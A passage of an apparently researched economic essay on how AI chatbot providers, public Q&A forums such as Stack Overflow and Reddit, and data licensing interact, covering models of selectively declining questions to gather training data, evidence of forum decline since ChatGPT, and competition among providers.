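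The launch also supports the warning about trust. goncalovelosa reported in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* that the announcement stood at minus 48 votes on the company's discussion site, and that all twelve replies were critical. The most popular reply was a question about how the company planned to make money from the platform. Members also objected that the new posts lacked the open licence that covers the original site. Their distrust had built up over earlier disputes, including one about a data deal with OpenAI, so it's hard to say how they would have received an unpaid exchange from a forum with no such history.

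Agents may use the site regardless of what its older members think. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported that new agent registrations rose to as much as ten times the earlier rate after the release of a ChatGPT plugin. Without the starting figure, we can infer little about how many useful posts the site has.

### Why a publisher might pay to share its data

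Paying for data raises a different problem, because the company that owns the data often competes with the provider for users. Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025) study a publisher in this position in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*. The publisher first decides what fraction α of its data to share. The provider then decides how much data, x, to buy from hired experts, up to the 1 − α it still lacks.

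Each user wants one piece of information, and stays with the publisher only if the provider has it from neither source. The publisher therefore keeps a share (1 − α)(1 − x) of the users. If serving all the users is worth 1 to either company, the payoffs are

publisher: (1 − α)(1 − x) + mα

provider: 1 − (1 − α)(1 − x) − cx − mα,

where c is the cost of a unit of expert data and m is the price the provider pays for a unit of the publisher's. A negative m means that the publisher pays the provider.

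In the paper's main example, c is 0.32 and m is −0.1, so the publisher has to pay to give its own data away. But if the publisher shared nothing, the provider would hire experts for everything, take all the users and end up with 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, leaving the publisher with zero. The table shows this outcome and three others, each with the provider's best response.

| Publisher shares | Provider buys from experts | Users who stay with the publisher | Publisher's payoff | Provider's payoff |
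|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 32% | 0.252 | 0.748 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The publisher does best by sharing 0.68. A full unit of expert data costs the provider 0.32 and wins over the fraction 1 − α of users that the shared data didn't. When the publisher shares 0.68, that fraction is only 0.32, so experts are no longer worth hiring. The publisher pays 0.068 to share the data and loses 68% of its users, but it keeps the other 32%, whom it would otherwise have lost too.

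Sharing benefits both companies because it saves the 0.32 that the provider would have spent on experts. If the data were free (m = 0), the publisher would keep the whole saving through the users who stay. At m = −0.1, the publisher gives 0.068 of the saving to the provider. If the provider had to pay 0.1 instead, it would end up with 0.612, less than the 0.68 it could get by relying on experts. The provider would refuse that deal if it could, but the model assumes a contract that requires it to accept whatever the publisher offers.

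In this version of the game, both companies can gain only if the publisher gives its data away or pays to share it. This result depends on expert data being a complete substitute for the publisher's. Taitler and colleagues also analyse cases where the two sources overlap less, and in those a positive price can benefit both companies. For example, if the overlap is half as strong and the provider pays 0.05 per unit, the publisher shares 0.55 and both do better than without a deal, with the publisher ending up with about 0.15 and the provider with about 0.70.

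### What providers pay for now

AI companies pay forums for training data. Stack Overflow has licensed its archive to Google and OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). AI labs pay a blanket fee to train on the site's public posts, and its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, called the arrangements "very similar to the Reddit deals" in *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*. This suggests the labs don't regard hired experts as a full replacement for years of public discussion, though they may also be paying to avoid lawsuits.

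Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, puts Reddit's "other revenue", which includes its data licences, at $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 35% on a year earlier. Sherwood News reports that Reddit made more than $200 million from licensing in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 35% rise, which implies about $36 million for the third quarter of 2025. The larger figure probably covers contracts that run for several years.

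Advertising brought Reddit $847 million in the same quarter, so a 6% fall in advertising would cost it about as much as all its other revenue brings in. Reddit is paid for its data, but it loses advertising revenue if AI answers built on that data keep people from visiting, which is the danger the data-sharing game describes. According to *Reddit Is Going Login Only* (Vargas, 2026), Reddit planned to start testing a login-only mode in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from collecting its posts without permission. If more forums do this, a provider will get less free data by holding back answers.

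A licence also can't supply discussions that never took place. If few people discuss a new library in public, the provider can hire experts to write about it. Companies such as Outlier and DataAnnotation already pay people to write and label training examples. *From Competition to Collaboration* calls this kind of work "prohibitively expensive", whereas the provider in the data-sharing game can afford to buy everything it needs. Both could be true, depending on the subject. Commissioning a replacement for all of Stack Overflow would cost too much, but a few hundred worked examples for one library might be affordable, if the provider can find anyone who knows it well.

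The ten-round example of selective response shows roughly what early data is worth. Suppose the provider buys one unit of data before the first round, which is the amount the forum produces in a round when everyone posts there. If it then answers everyone, it earns 2.93 over the ten rounds. Without that data, it would earn 2.36 by always answering and 2.54 with the best of the silent plans considered earlier. It could therefore spend up to 0.39 on the data, about 13% of its revenue, and still do better than with the best silent plan.

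Providers can also have a model write its own training data. Given the manual for a new library, a model can produce thousands of exercises and solutions far more cheaply than experts could. But the solutions may repeat the model's misunderstandings, and training on unchecked output can make later models worse. Data from people can have the same problem, because a paid expert or a forum member can paste in text from a chatbot. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that paying by volume encourages this. His alternative relies on AI tools producing too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. By paying creators extra for scarce and valuable work, a platform can make it worthwhile to do that work by hand, even if the platform can't tell human work from AI output.

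For code, a provider can avoid many of these problems by checking solutions automatically. The provider gives the model a programming task with tests, lets it try many solutions, and rewards those that pass. A person may still have to write the task, but nobody has to write the answer, and a false belief about a library usually causes a test to fail. However, the model learns only what the tests cover, and a solution can pass them all and still be insecure or too tangled to maintain.

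### Whether models still need forum posts about new software

A current coding agent doesn't have to rely on its training when someone asks about a library released last month. It can read the documentation and any public source code, write and run a short program, and use the error messages to correct itself. It can do all this while the user waits, without forum posts or further training.

The recent history of programming tools supports this view. In November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, people asked 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow. By September 2026 the monthly number had fallen by 99%, yet AI systems had become far better at programming. That progress evidently didn't require a steady supply of new forum questions. Still, the models had more than a decade of older posts to learn from, and we can't infer from their general progress how well they handle the newest libraries.

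Even the examples used to argue for sharing solutions suggest that agents can often manage alone. Stack Overflow, which has a product to sell, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that spends 20 minutes working out how to handle a library change, although another agent solved the same problem five minutes earlier. goncalovelosa describes a real case in which Claude Code spent 15 minutes on an outdated way of connecting to a database through a tool called Prisma. Somebody had posted the solution three weeks earlier on GitHub, where programmers report problems to each other. An earlier answer would have saved time and money in both cases, but in the second the answer was already public, so the agent needed a better search more than another forum post.

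Running code may reveal that a function fails, but not whether its developers consider this a fault and plan to fix it. Some faults also appear only under conditions that the agent has no reason to try. One popular question in the Stack Exchange data was about LangGraph, a tool for building AI agents, which failed to resume properly after an interruption when more than one copy of the program was running. An agent that tested a single copy would have missed the fault, but someone who had encountered it in a working product could have explained it in a sentence.

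That question had a perplexity of 63, but this is weak evidence that today's systems need help with it. The score came from a small model that was older than the tool and had only the question as input, with no documentation or way to run code.

People who still use forums seem to bring harder problems. In a Stack Overflow survey quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but developers reported asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers there. If their problems are harder, each new discussion may be worth more to a provider than the average old one, though there are far fewer of them.

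The selective response example shows how much a provider must know at the start for silence to stop being profitable. The table compares plans in which the provider stays silent for some number of rounds and then answers everyone. It assumes that the provider gets its first data from documentation and its own experiments, and that everything else stays the same.

| Accuracy at the start | Most profitable number of silent rounds | Gain over always answering |
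|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 7.9% |
| 26% | 2 | 7.2% |
| 45% | 1 | 5.0% |
| 59% | 0 | none |

Starting with a little knowledge hardly changes the case for silence, because that knowledge mostly replaces the first silent round. But once the system starts at 59% accuracy, slightly better than the forum's value of 0.5, even one silent round loses money. An agent that can read the manual and test its own code may well start above that level on a typical new library.

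The same may not hold for subjects that a computer can't test. If a city changes its rules for parking permits, a chatbot can read the new rules, but only people who have applied can say which documents the office really asks for. An agent can't learn this by running a program, so the provider would have to ask those people, pay them, or wait for them to discuss it in public.

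## Whether declined questions reach public forums

A provider that waits for public discussion of a new subject benefits only if the people its chatbot turns away then ask in public. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that they all do, and in their ten-round example, declining to answer for four rounds is worthwhile only if roughly 70% or more do. Most of the evidence consists of estimates of how many people stopped posting when a chatbot began to answer, which don't show how many would start again if it declined.

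### What happened when ChatGPT began to answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates the effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four others whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

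The researchers used weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted the equation

log(posts) = site + week + β·T + error.

The site term accounts for how busy each site usually is, and the week term accounts for anything that raised or lowered posting on every site at once, such as a holiday. T is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much posting on Stack Overflow changed relative to the other sites. The estimate was −0.163. Since e^(−0.163) is 0.85, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower over the 25 weeks after the release than it would otherwise have been.

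The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, after years of falling by about 7,000 a year. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too.

New questions matter most for selective response, but the evidence on them is weaker. Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, with a margin of error that just includes no change, so answers account for more of the measured loss.

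Posts fell most steeply for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT had plenty of material to learn from. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics cards, rose slightly, though this could be chance. This is the most encouraging result for the idea of holding back answers, because people kept asking in public about subjects on which the chatbot was probably weak. But they did so without being refused, so a provider may get some of the public data it wants on a new subject just because its system handles the subject badly and users notice.

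### Why Reddit did not follow

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found a similar, marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow but no sign of a decline on Reddit. They compared the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, both for the 50 most popular Stack Overflow topics and for Reddit groups on matching subjects.

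Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties. People visit Stack Overflow for answers, which a chatbot can supply, whereas Reddit's programmers also come for each other's company. This is plausible, but the Reddit figures count every post in a group, including news, career advice and project showcases, so technical questions could have fallen while the total held steady. The comparison also ends in March 2023, less than four months after the release.

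If the social explanation is right, refused users who already belong to such a group have an obvious place to ask. A provider may find that conversation harder to learn from than a Stack Overflow thread, where the asker marks the answer that worked.

### The decline since 2023

Stack Overflow's losses became much larger after these studies ended. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the annual totals.

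| Year | New questions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

The monthly total fell below 1,000 in September 2026, and Cornelißen counted 808 questions in the first 24 days of October, which suggests a similar total for that month. Small changes in these figures mean little. PPC Land reported a rise of a third between June and July 2026, but Cornelißen's later count put July 31% below June. The database leaves out deleted questions, and there has been more time to delete questions from older months, so the true decline since the peak is probably steeper than these counts show.

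AI did not cause all of the decline, since questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had nearly halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. Many users blame a harsh culture. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content also affected the numbers.

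Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their estimate in May 2023 because, after that, the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. Chatbots had improved at mathematics, and good models had become available in Russia and China. Their estimated 25% fall can therefore be read as an effect of AI, unlike the later fall of 99%. If providers began to decline questions, they could reverse at most the part of the decline that AI caused. Someone who left because moderators kept closing their questions would still have that reason to stay away.

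### Who has left, and what the rest ask

The argument for declining questions also depends on who is left on the forums to answer them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time authors fell by about 8%, those by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts by about 22%, and those by people with more than 100 by about 15%. Experienced users and experts reduced their answers more than their questions. The researchers suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer people were there to see the answers.

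Kenny Ching, who led a study at the University of Auckland, offers a related explanation called "signal compression". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*, experts lose interest when AI can produce something that looks as good as their own answers. Ching imagines them asking, "Why should I make an effort to share my expertise and participate?" This would give open refusals a benefit that Taitler and Ben-Porat's model leaves out, because people who knew a new library would stand out again if chatbots openly declined questions about it.

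The two main studies disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time authors had declined the least. One team compared Stack Overflow with its own previous year and the other compared it with different forums, so they may have removed different background trends. The disagreement matters because many of the people whose questions a chatbot refuses to answer would be first-time authors on a forum.

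Several sources suggest that the remaining questions are harder. Burtch and colleagues found more words of six or more letters in them, though this is a crude sign of difficulty. *From Competition to Collaboration* cites other research that found more difficult questions after ChatGPT's release, and interprets this as people taking to forums the questions chatbots can't handle. However, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at votes and found almost no change in the shares of well-received and badly received posts, so the early losses included good questions as well as trivial ones.

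If people already take their hardest problems to a forum, refusals will mostly add questions that the chatbot would otherwise have answered. The provider would learn little from these questions on an established subject, because the chatbot gets most of them right. When the subject is new, however, they include some where the user would have accepted a wrong answer and never posted, and a public discussion of those would be valuable.

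### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT cut users off from its answers, as a provider's refusals would. The authorities announced the ban on 31 March 2023, it took effect the next day, and the service returned four weeks later. Three studies use records from GitHub, where people store code and collaborate on it, to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain in the weeks just before and after the ban began. It measures output, such as the number of lines of code people added and easy problems they resolved. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) looks at releases of finished software. Release patterns in Italy did not differ on the day of the announcement or over the first weekend. One explanation it offers is that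 people who work from home at weekends could easily get round the ban with a VPN, which hides their location.

*Beyond Code* (2025) comes closest to measuring public questions. It compares Italy with France and Portugal and counts discussions, reviews of other people's code, and new "issues", in which users report faults or request changes. An issue can contain a question that its author might otherwise have asked a chatbot. But users took part in only about one discussion a week per 100 people, so even if the ban had doubled that rate, it would have added only about one more.

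GitHub activity is also a poor proxy for forum posts. A programmer who loses access to ChatGPT may write less code and so run into fewer problems to ask about. They could then post fewer questions even if they became more willing to ask in public.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that use of tools to bypass the block rose sharply after the ban. Some affected users evidently tried to get back to the chatbot rather than find someone else to ask. Four weeks may also have been too short for old habits to return, since Stack Overflow's steady decline did not begin until about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. A service outage is an even weaker test, because most end within hours and users can wait.

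Russia and China provide better evidence about long periods without a chatbot. ChatGPT was officially unavailable there from the start, and their programming forums lost less activity than Stack Overflow did. This suggests that people without easy access to a chatbot keep asking in public. Users who are refused today may behave differently, however, because most of them have already stopped asking in public.

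### Searches with and without an AI summary

Google's AI Overviews show what people do when an AI answer is missing but the rest of the page still works, because Google includes these summaries for only some searches. Simply comparing searches with and without them would be misleading, because the summaries may appear more often for questions that need only a short answer, and people click on fewer results for those questions anyway. This problem affects a February 2026 analysis by the marketing company Ahrefs, which linked the summaries to a 58% lower click rate for top-ranking pages.

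A randomised experiment avoids the problem. PPC Land describes one with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. The first figure suggests that withholding a summary would raise clicks by about two thirds, from about 60 to 100.

The summaries did not measurably improve how people rated their experience. Withholding an AI answer may therefore do users little harm when good alternatives are easy to reach. A chatbot that declines a question about a new library usually offers no such alternatives, unless it also searches the web and shows the results.

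More clicks can lead to more new content even if the visitors write nothing, because commercial publishers earn money from visitors, which helps pay for new articles. In April 2026 Bauer Media Group announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary, with the loss of 160 jobs, and named falling clicks from AI Overviews as one of three pressures. A provider that wants professionally written articles to train on could help keep the writers in business by leaving out some summaries. Google argues that the remaining clicks are worth more because the people who still click are more interested. If so, publishers' losses would be smaller than the fall in clicks suggests.

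A forum gains only if some of the extra visitors write something, and most do not.

### From a visit to a question

Burtch and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced Stack Overflow's traffic by about a million visitors a day, or 12%, which implies a little over 8 million daily visitors before its release in late 2022. The site was then receiving about 3,600 questions a day, or roughly one for every 2,300 visitors. At that rate, a thousand extra visitors would post less than half a question on average.

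Most of those visitors, however, had arrived from a search engine and found an existing answer. Someone with a problem in a week-old library finds nothing and has more reason to post a question. The rate for new topics must be higher than the average, though these figures don't measure the difference.

Surveys also suggest that reading is much more common than asking. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month, but 31% had never asked, answered, voted or commented, and another 38% did so less than once a year. About 35% said at least some of their visits followed a problem with an AI tool. Failed AI answers therefore send some people to the forum, but most of them probably read without posting.

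In Stack Overflow's latest survey, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% said they were visiting more often to check the sources of AI answers, down from the year before.

Developers can also look for answers outside public forums. Stack Overflow says in its marketing that 75% of developers turn to other people when they don't trust an AI's output, but those people can include colleagues. In the 2026 survey, 72% named the people they work with as a place to look for specific answers, 63% named the code and 60% the documentation. When a colleague answers a question in a private message, a provider has nothing to collect.

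None of this shows whether refused users reach the 70% in Taitler and Ben-Porat's example. Their model assumes that everyone who uses the forum posts there, so the figure is best read as requiring refused users to post at least 70% as often as people who choose the forum first. That seems doubtful, because people who prefer the forum presumably include its regular contributors, whereas those who tried a chatbot first may have wanted to avoid writing out a question and waiting for strangers to answer.

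### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev found that users often try the same chatbot again after it declines a question. Kireyev's records end with the conversation, so they can't show which users then gave up, tried another chatbot or asked a person.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while looking for support.

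Participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to the middle, although opinions varied widely. Together, the two groups rated long-term effects at 4.1 and immediate effects at 3.5, so a refusal that is upsetting at the time may seem more reasonable later.

Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal should be judged by the whole experience, from what the person expected beforehand to what happens afterwards. Their participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, refuse without withdrawing support, and suggest help that suited the person. People in distress need a therapist, a friend or a crisis line more than a public thread, and many would not want to post publicly. Sending them to a forum after a refusal is therefore a poor aim, even if it might benefit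 training data.

Some users write publicly about being refused, and the researchers took their examples from news reports and Reddit. But these posts were mostly complaints about the refusal, so a provider could learn more from them about when its chatbot should decline than about the subject the user had raised.

Tailored referrals could still be useful for technical questions. A chatbot that declined to explain a new library could name the project's own forum and offer to draft a post from the conversation, with private code removed. The user would have less to write, which should raise the share who ask in public.

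### Whether a smaller forum could still answer

A refused user who posts the question on a forum still needs someone to answer it. *Good Question!* tracked new Stack Overflow questions in the second half of 2022 and found that 14% to 21% had an answer within hours, depending on the experimental group. But about 21% of the sampled questions had disappeared by the time the researchers checked back, mostly through the kind of deletion that happens to unanswered questions. Some declined questions would have been lost this way even when the forum was large.

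By September 2026, the site was receiving about 32 questions a day. The remaining experts have far fewer questions to deal with, so the drop does not by itself mean slower or worse answers. Speed and quality depend more on how many people are willing to answer for each person who asks, and a large provider could quickly lower that ratio. If it declined 1,000 programming questions a day and only 5% of those users posted on the site, the site would get 50 more questions a day, more than doubling its workload.

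New askers can go on to answer other people's questions. In *Good Question!*, researchers gave randomly chosen questions an anonymous upvote. Within four weeks, 18.4% of users who received one had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who didn't. A substantial part of the difference arose because upvoted questions were more visible and more likely to be answered, and people who had received help seemed more inclined to give it. The effect on answering was still present after twelve weeks.

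An influx of refused users could therefore help revive a forum, provided that enough of them got answers at first. Few of those whose first questions went unanswered would stay to help others. The users studied all posted before ChatGPT's release, and someone who comes to a forum only because a chatbot declined to answer may be less inclined to stay.

The people who know a new library may not be on Stack Overflow. Cornelißen recommends asking on the project's own forum or in its GitHub discussions, where a provider could still collect the answers if the site allows it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East warns that expert discussion could also shift to private channels on services such as Slack and Discord, where questions and answers never become public data.

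Suppose a chatbot declines 1,000 questions about a new library. The search experiment gives good reason to expect that more people will look at other websites, though it measured searches rather than chatbot conversations. If all 1,000 people visited Stack Overflow and posted at the average 2022 rate, they would post less than one question in total. To post 50, they would need a rate more than 100 times as high. That is conceivable for people whose problem has no existing answer, but it is an assumption, because none of these studies follows a large group of people from a refusal to a forum. At the 2022 deletion rate, about 40 of the 50 questions would survive. How many of those would now get a correct answer depends on who is still there to read them, which counts of new questions don't measure.

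## What changes when users can turn to a rival provider

Once somebody has explained on a public forum how to fix a problem in a new library, any AI company that can collect the page can train on the explanation, not just the company whose chatbot declined to answer the question. With a single provider this makes no difference, because the firm that loses users by declining also later has the better chatbot. With several, only the firm that declines loses users, but all of them gain the data, so each would prefer that a competitor decline.

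Taitler and Ben-Porat conjecture, without modeling it, that competing providers would face a "tragedy of the commons", in which a resource that many people use is ruined because nobody has enough reason to protect it. *From Competition to Collaboration* makes the same comparison when describing how AI companies wear down the forums they rely on. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) argues that a shortage of new public content should worry AI developers as well as the forums' supporters. Developers as a group do have reason to worry, but a single developer that tried to prevent the shortage would mostly be helping its competitors.

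### Two providers and one forum

Suppose the ten-round example of selective response has two identical providers, both of which train on everything people post. Users choose among the two providers and the forum by the same formula as before. When one provider is silent, they choose between its rival and the forum. Each provider either always answers or stays silent for three rounds, the most profitable length of silence for a provider without a rival. The table gives one provider's revenue over the ten rounds, using illustrative figures that do not come from Taitler and Ben-Porat's paper.

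| | Rival always answers | Rival silent for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.682 | 0.770 |
| Silent for three rounds | 0.667 | 0.737 |

If both providers stay silent, each earns 8% more than if both always answer. But whatever its rival does, a provider earns more by answering. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if each considers only its own revenue, both will answer and both will earn less.

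If only one provider stays silent, it loses 0.052 in the first three rounds and later recovers only 0.037 through better data. Its rival also gains 0.037 from better data, at no loss, plus 0.051 from having no competing chatbot for three rounds. A payment from the rival of just over 0.015 would therefore make silence worthwhile, and the rival could afford it many times over. However, an agreement between competitors to answer fewer questions could violate competition law. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) models two AI firms that benefit from each other's openness and derives the standard alternative, a subsidy equal to the benefit to others that a firm ignores.

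Some silence is still profitable under competition in this example. If one provider stays silent for the first two rounds, when it has few users to lose, and its rival keeps answering, the silent provider earns 0.691, or 1.3% more than by always answering. The rival earns slightly more, 0.697. Competition makes silence in the third round unprofitable, and that round brought most of the gain for a provider with no rival.

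The formula probably exaggerates how many users a second provider draws away from the forum, because it treats a near-copy of an existing chatbot as a completely separate option. But the example also assumes that users return as soon as the silent provider starts answering again, which makes silence look better than it would if they returned more slowly.

### Users who don't come back

That assumption matters a great deal. In the original example with a single provider, permanently losing about 4% of users would cancel the gain from three silent rounds, and the gain from four is more fragile still. Let s be the share of later users that four silent rounds cost the provider, and suppose those users take their questions to a rival chatbot and post nothing on the forum, so the data grow exactly as before. Later revenue then shrinks by a factor of (1 − s)², and the gain from silence disappears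 when

(1 − s)² × 2.484 = 2.356,

which gives an s of about 2.6%.

Most later users would not have asked about the topic while the provider was silent. If one in five had asked and been refused, the gain would disappear once about 13% of them left for good. These figures are only illustrative, like those in the table for two providers.

The break-even point is much lower if people use the same chatbot for everything. Somebody who leaves because of one library also stops asking the chatbot about cooking and tax. If the library brings in 1% of the provider's revenue, the gain on that topic adds only about 0.05% to the total. With the same squared revenue curve for the whole business, permanently losing about 3 users in every 10,000 would cancel that gain. A provider that wants to hold back answers therefore has good reason to point refused users to the forum and keep them using the chatbot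 for everything else.

### Learning while competing for users

A provider that explores, by answering some questions it would usually decline, can keep the results to itself, but rivals can still make the drawbacks of exploring outweigh the benefits.

In the 2017 version of *Competing Bandits*, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu study two firms that choose from the same set of options, such as different ways of answering a question, without knowing how good each one is. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm. That firm picks an option and sees the result, but learns nothing from its rival's users. A "greedy" firm always picks the option that looks best so far, while an exploring firm sometimes tries others and would normally do better in the long run.

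Whether a firm that explores survives long enough to benefit depends on how users choose. Suppose users know how each firm learns, but not how earlier users fared, and always pick the firm with the higher expected quality, however small the difference. When one firm explores for the first time, its expected quality drops slightly below that of its greedy rival, so the next user goes to the rival. The rival learns from that user and looks at least as good to the following one. The exploring firm gets no new data and never recovers, so both firms do best by being greedy.

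Exploring works better for a firm if some users choose a provider at random, because the firm then always has somebody to learn from. If it learns sufficiently faster than its rival, it eventually wins everyone who compares quality. But any exploring firm can still lose to a copy of itself that makes the greedy choice a little more often. If users respond gradually to differences in quality, as in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, a better learner wins under weaker conditions, though it may end up with only slightly more than half of the market.

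With Guy Aridor, the same researchers later added simulations to *Competing Bandits*. Two firms chose among ten options and competed for 2,000 users, who went to whichever firm had the better average over its last 100 results. In one set of problems, where the options varied widely in quality, the outcome depended on how many users each firm had served before the competition began.

| Customers each firm served beforehand | Exploring firm's share against a greedy rival |
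|---|---|
| 20 | 31% |
| 250 | 72% |
| 500 | 75% |

With only 20 earlier customers, the contest was usually settled almost at once. On average, the 68th user was the last to choose a different firm from the previous user. The researchers call this a "death spiral", in which a firm that falls behind gets fewer users to learn from and so falls further behind. The exploring firm doesn't always lose, though. In another set of problems, where one option was clearly better than nine equal ones, it won 68% of the market even with few earlier customers.

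An early lead changed each firm's best strategy. A firm that had the market to itself for the first 200 users could experiment without losing any of them to a competitor. A greedy newcomer later won 12% of the market if the incumbent had explored during that period, and 30% if the incumbent had been greedy. Exploring was a bad choice for the newcomer, which won only 0.3% when it explored against an exploring incumbent.

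The incumbent's advantage came mostly from its data. When the researchers let an exploring incumbent keep only its data, the greedy newcomer won 15%, compared with 34% when the incumbent kept only its reputation. Users did best when the market had an established leader, because the leader had a reason to explore. Adding more greedy firms that all started together did not help users and, if anything, left them slightly worse off.

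Selective response probably needs more protection from competition than this kind of exploration does. An exploring firm in these simulations keeps what it learns, whereas a provider that waits for a public discussion lets its rivals learn from the same material. Competition also increases the pressure to guess rather than abstain, since a user who dislikes a refusal can look for an answer elsewhere.

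Habit could give providers more room to explore. The exploring firm's share rose to 76% when 10% of simulated users chose at random and the contest ran for 10,000 users instead of 2,000, compared with 30% when everyone chose based on recent quality. Allcott and colleagues found that search users stay with their default out of inattention, and chatbot users who did the same would similarly help the provider they stayed with.

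### How a lead in data can grow

Firms that learn from their own users may not stay in competition for long. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two firms that take turns investing in quality. If Δ is the first firm's lead in quality, its share of users is (1 + Δ)/2, up to a maximum of 1. For either firm, the cost of raising quality by x is

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α how much user data matter. Having more users makes the next improvement cheaper.

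For example, if γ is 1, α is 0.4, and the firms have 70% and 30% of the users, raising quality by 0.2 costs the larger firm 0.044 and the smaller one 0.076. The larger firm therefore invests more and attracts more users, which lowers its costs again. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough time, the market "tips" to one firm from almost any starting point. Once it has tipped, the smaller firm stops investing because the leader could cheaply match any improvement, and the leader then has little reason to invest either. The leader's user data then serves mainly as a barrier to new firms. A newcomer without much better technology can take over only if it wins more than half of the users immediately after launch.

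If the firms had to share their user data, the same improvement would cost each of them 0.02 and the force behind tipping would disappear. Total welfare could rise or fall, because two active firms also pay for two research programmes. Prüfer and Schottmüller's numerical results suggest that sharing is beneficial when data matter greatly.

Rival providers can all learn from the same forum posts, provided that each can collect them. When forums are the main source of data on a subject, the leading provider is therefore less likely to widen its lead, but no provider has much reason to refuse questions to encourage new posts, because rivals would benefit too. If providers learn mainly from their own users instead, each keeps the benefit of what it learns, but one provider is more likely to come to dominate the market.

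The tipping result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller explain that if quality had a limit, the smaller firm would catch up once the leader neared it. A chatbot's accuracy on one programming library can't exceed 100%, so a lead on that library should fade. For a chatbot as a whole, new subjects keep appearing, so a model without a limit seems more realistic.

Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, also model this competition and find that data generated by use tend to concentrate market power, and that individual users ignore the wider effects of the data they contribute. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies and assumes that old data lose value as people's questions change. In its model, several companies can coexist indefinitely unless feedback exceeds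 a certain strength, in which case one company takes the whole market.

### The chatbot market in late 2026

Estimates of concentration in the chatbot market depend on what they count. According to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, Gemini had 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT's estimated share across six chatbots in September as above 81%, counting apps as well as websites. Economists often summarise such shares by adding up their squares and calculating how many equal-sized firms would give the same total. The result is about two and a half firms for web visits and about one and a half for web and app sessions. By the second measure, ChatGPT's position is much closer to that of the lone provider in Taitler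 and Ben-Porat's model.

ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from 78% to 54% in one year, while Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8% (The Decoder, 2026). In mobile apps, ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Grok's rose from 1.6% to 15.2% (Fortune, 2026). The market was growing, however, and Hale (2026) reports that ChatGPT still has more than a billion monthly users.

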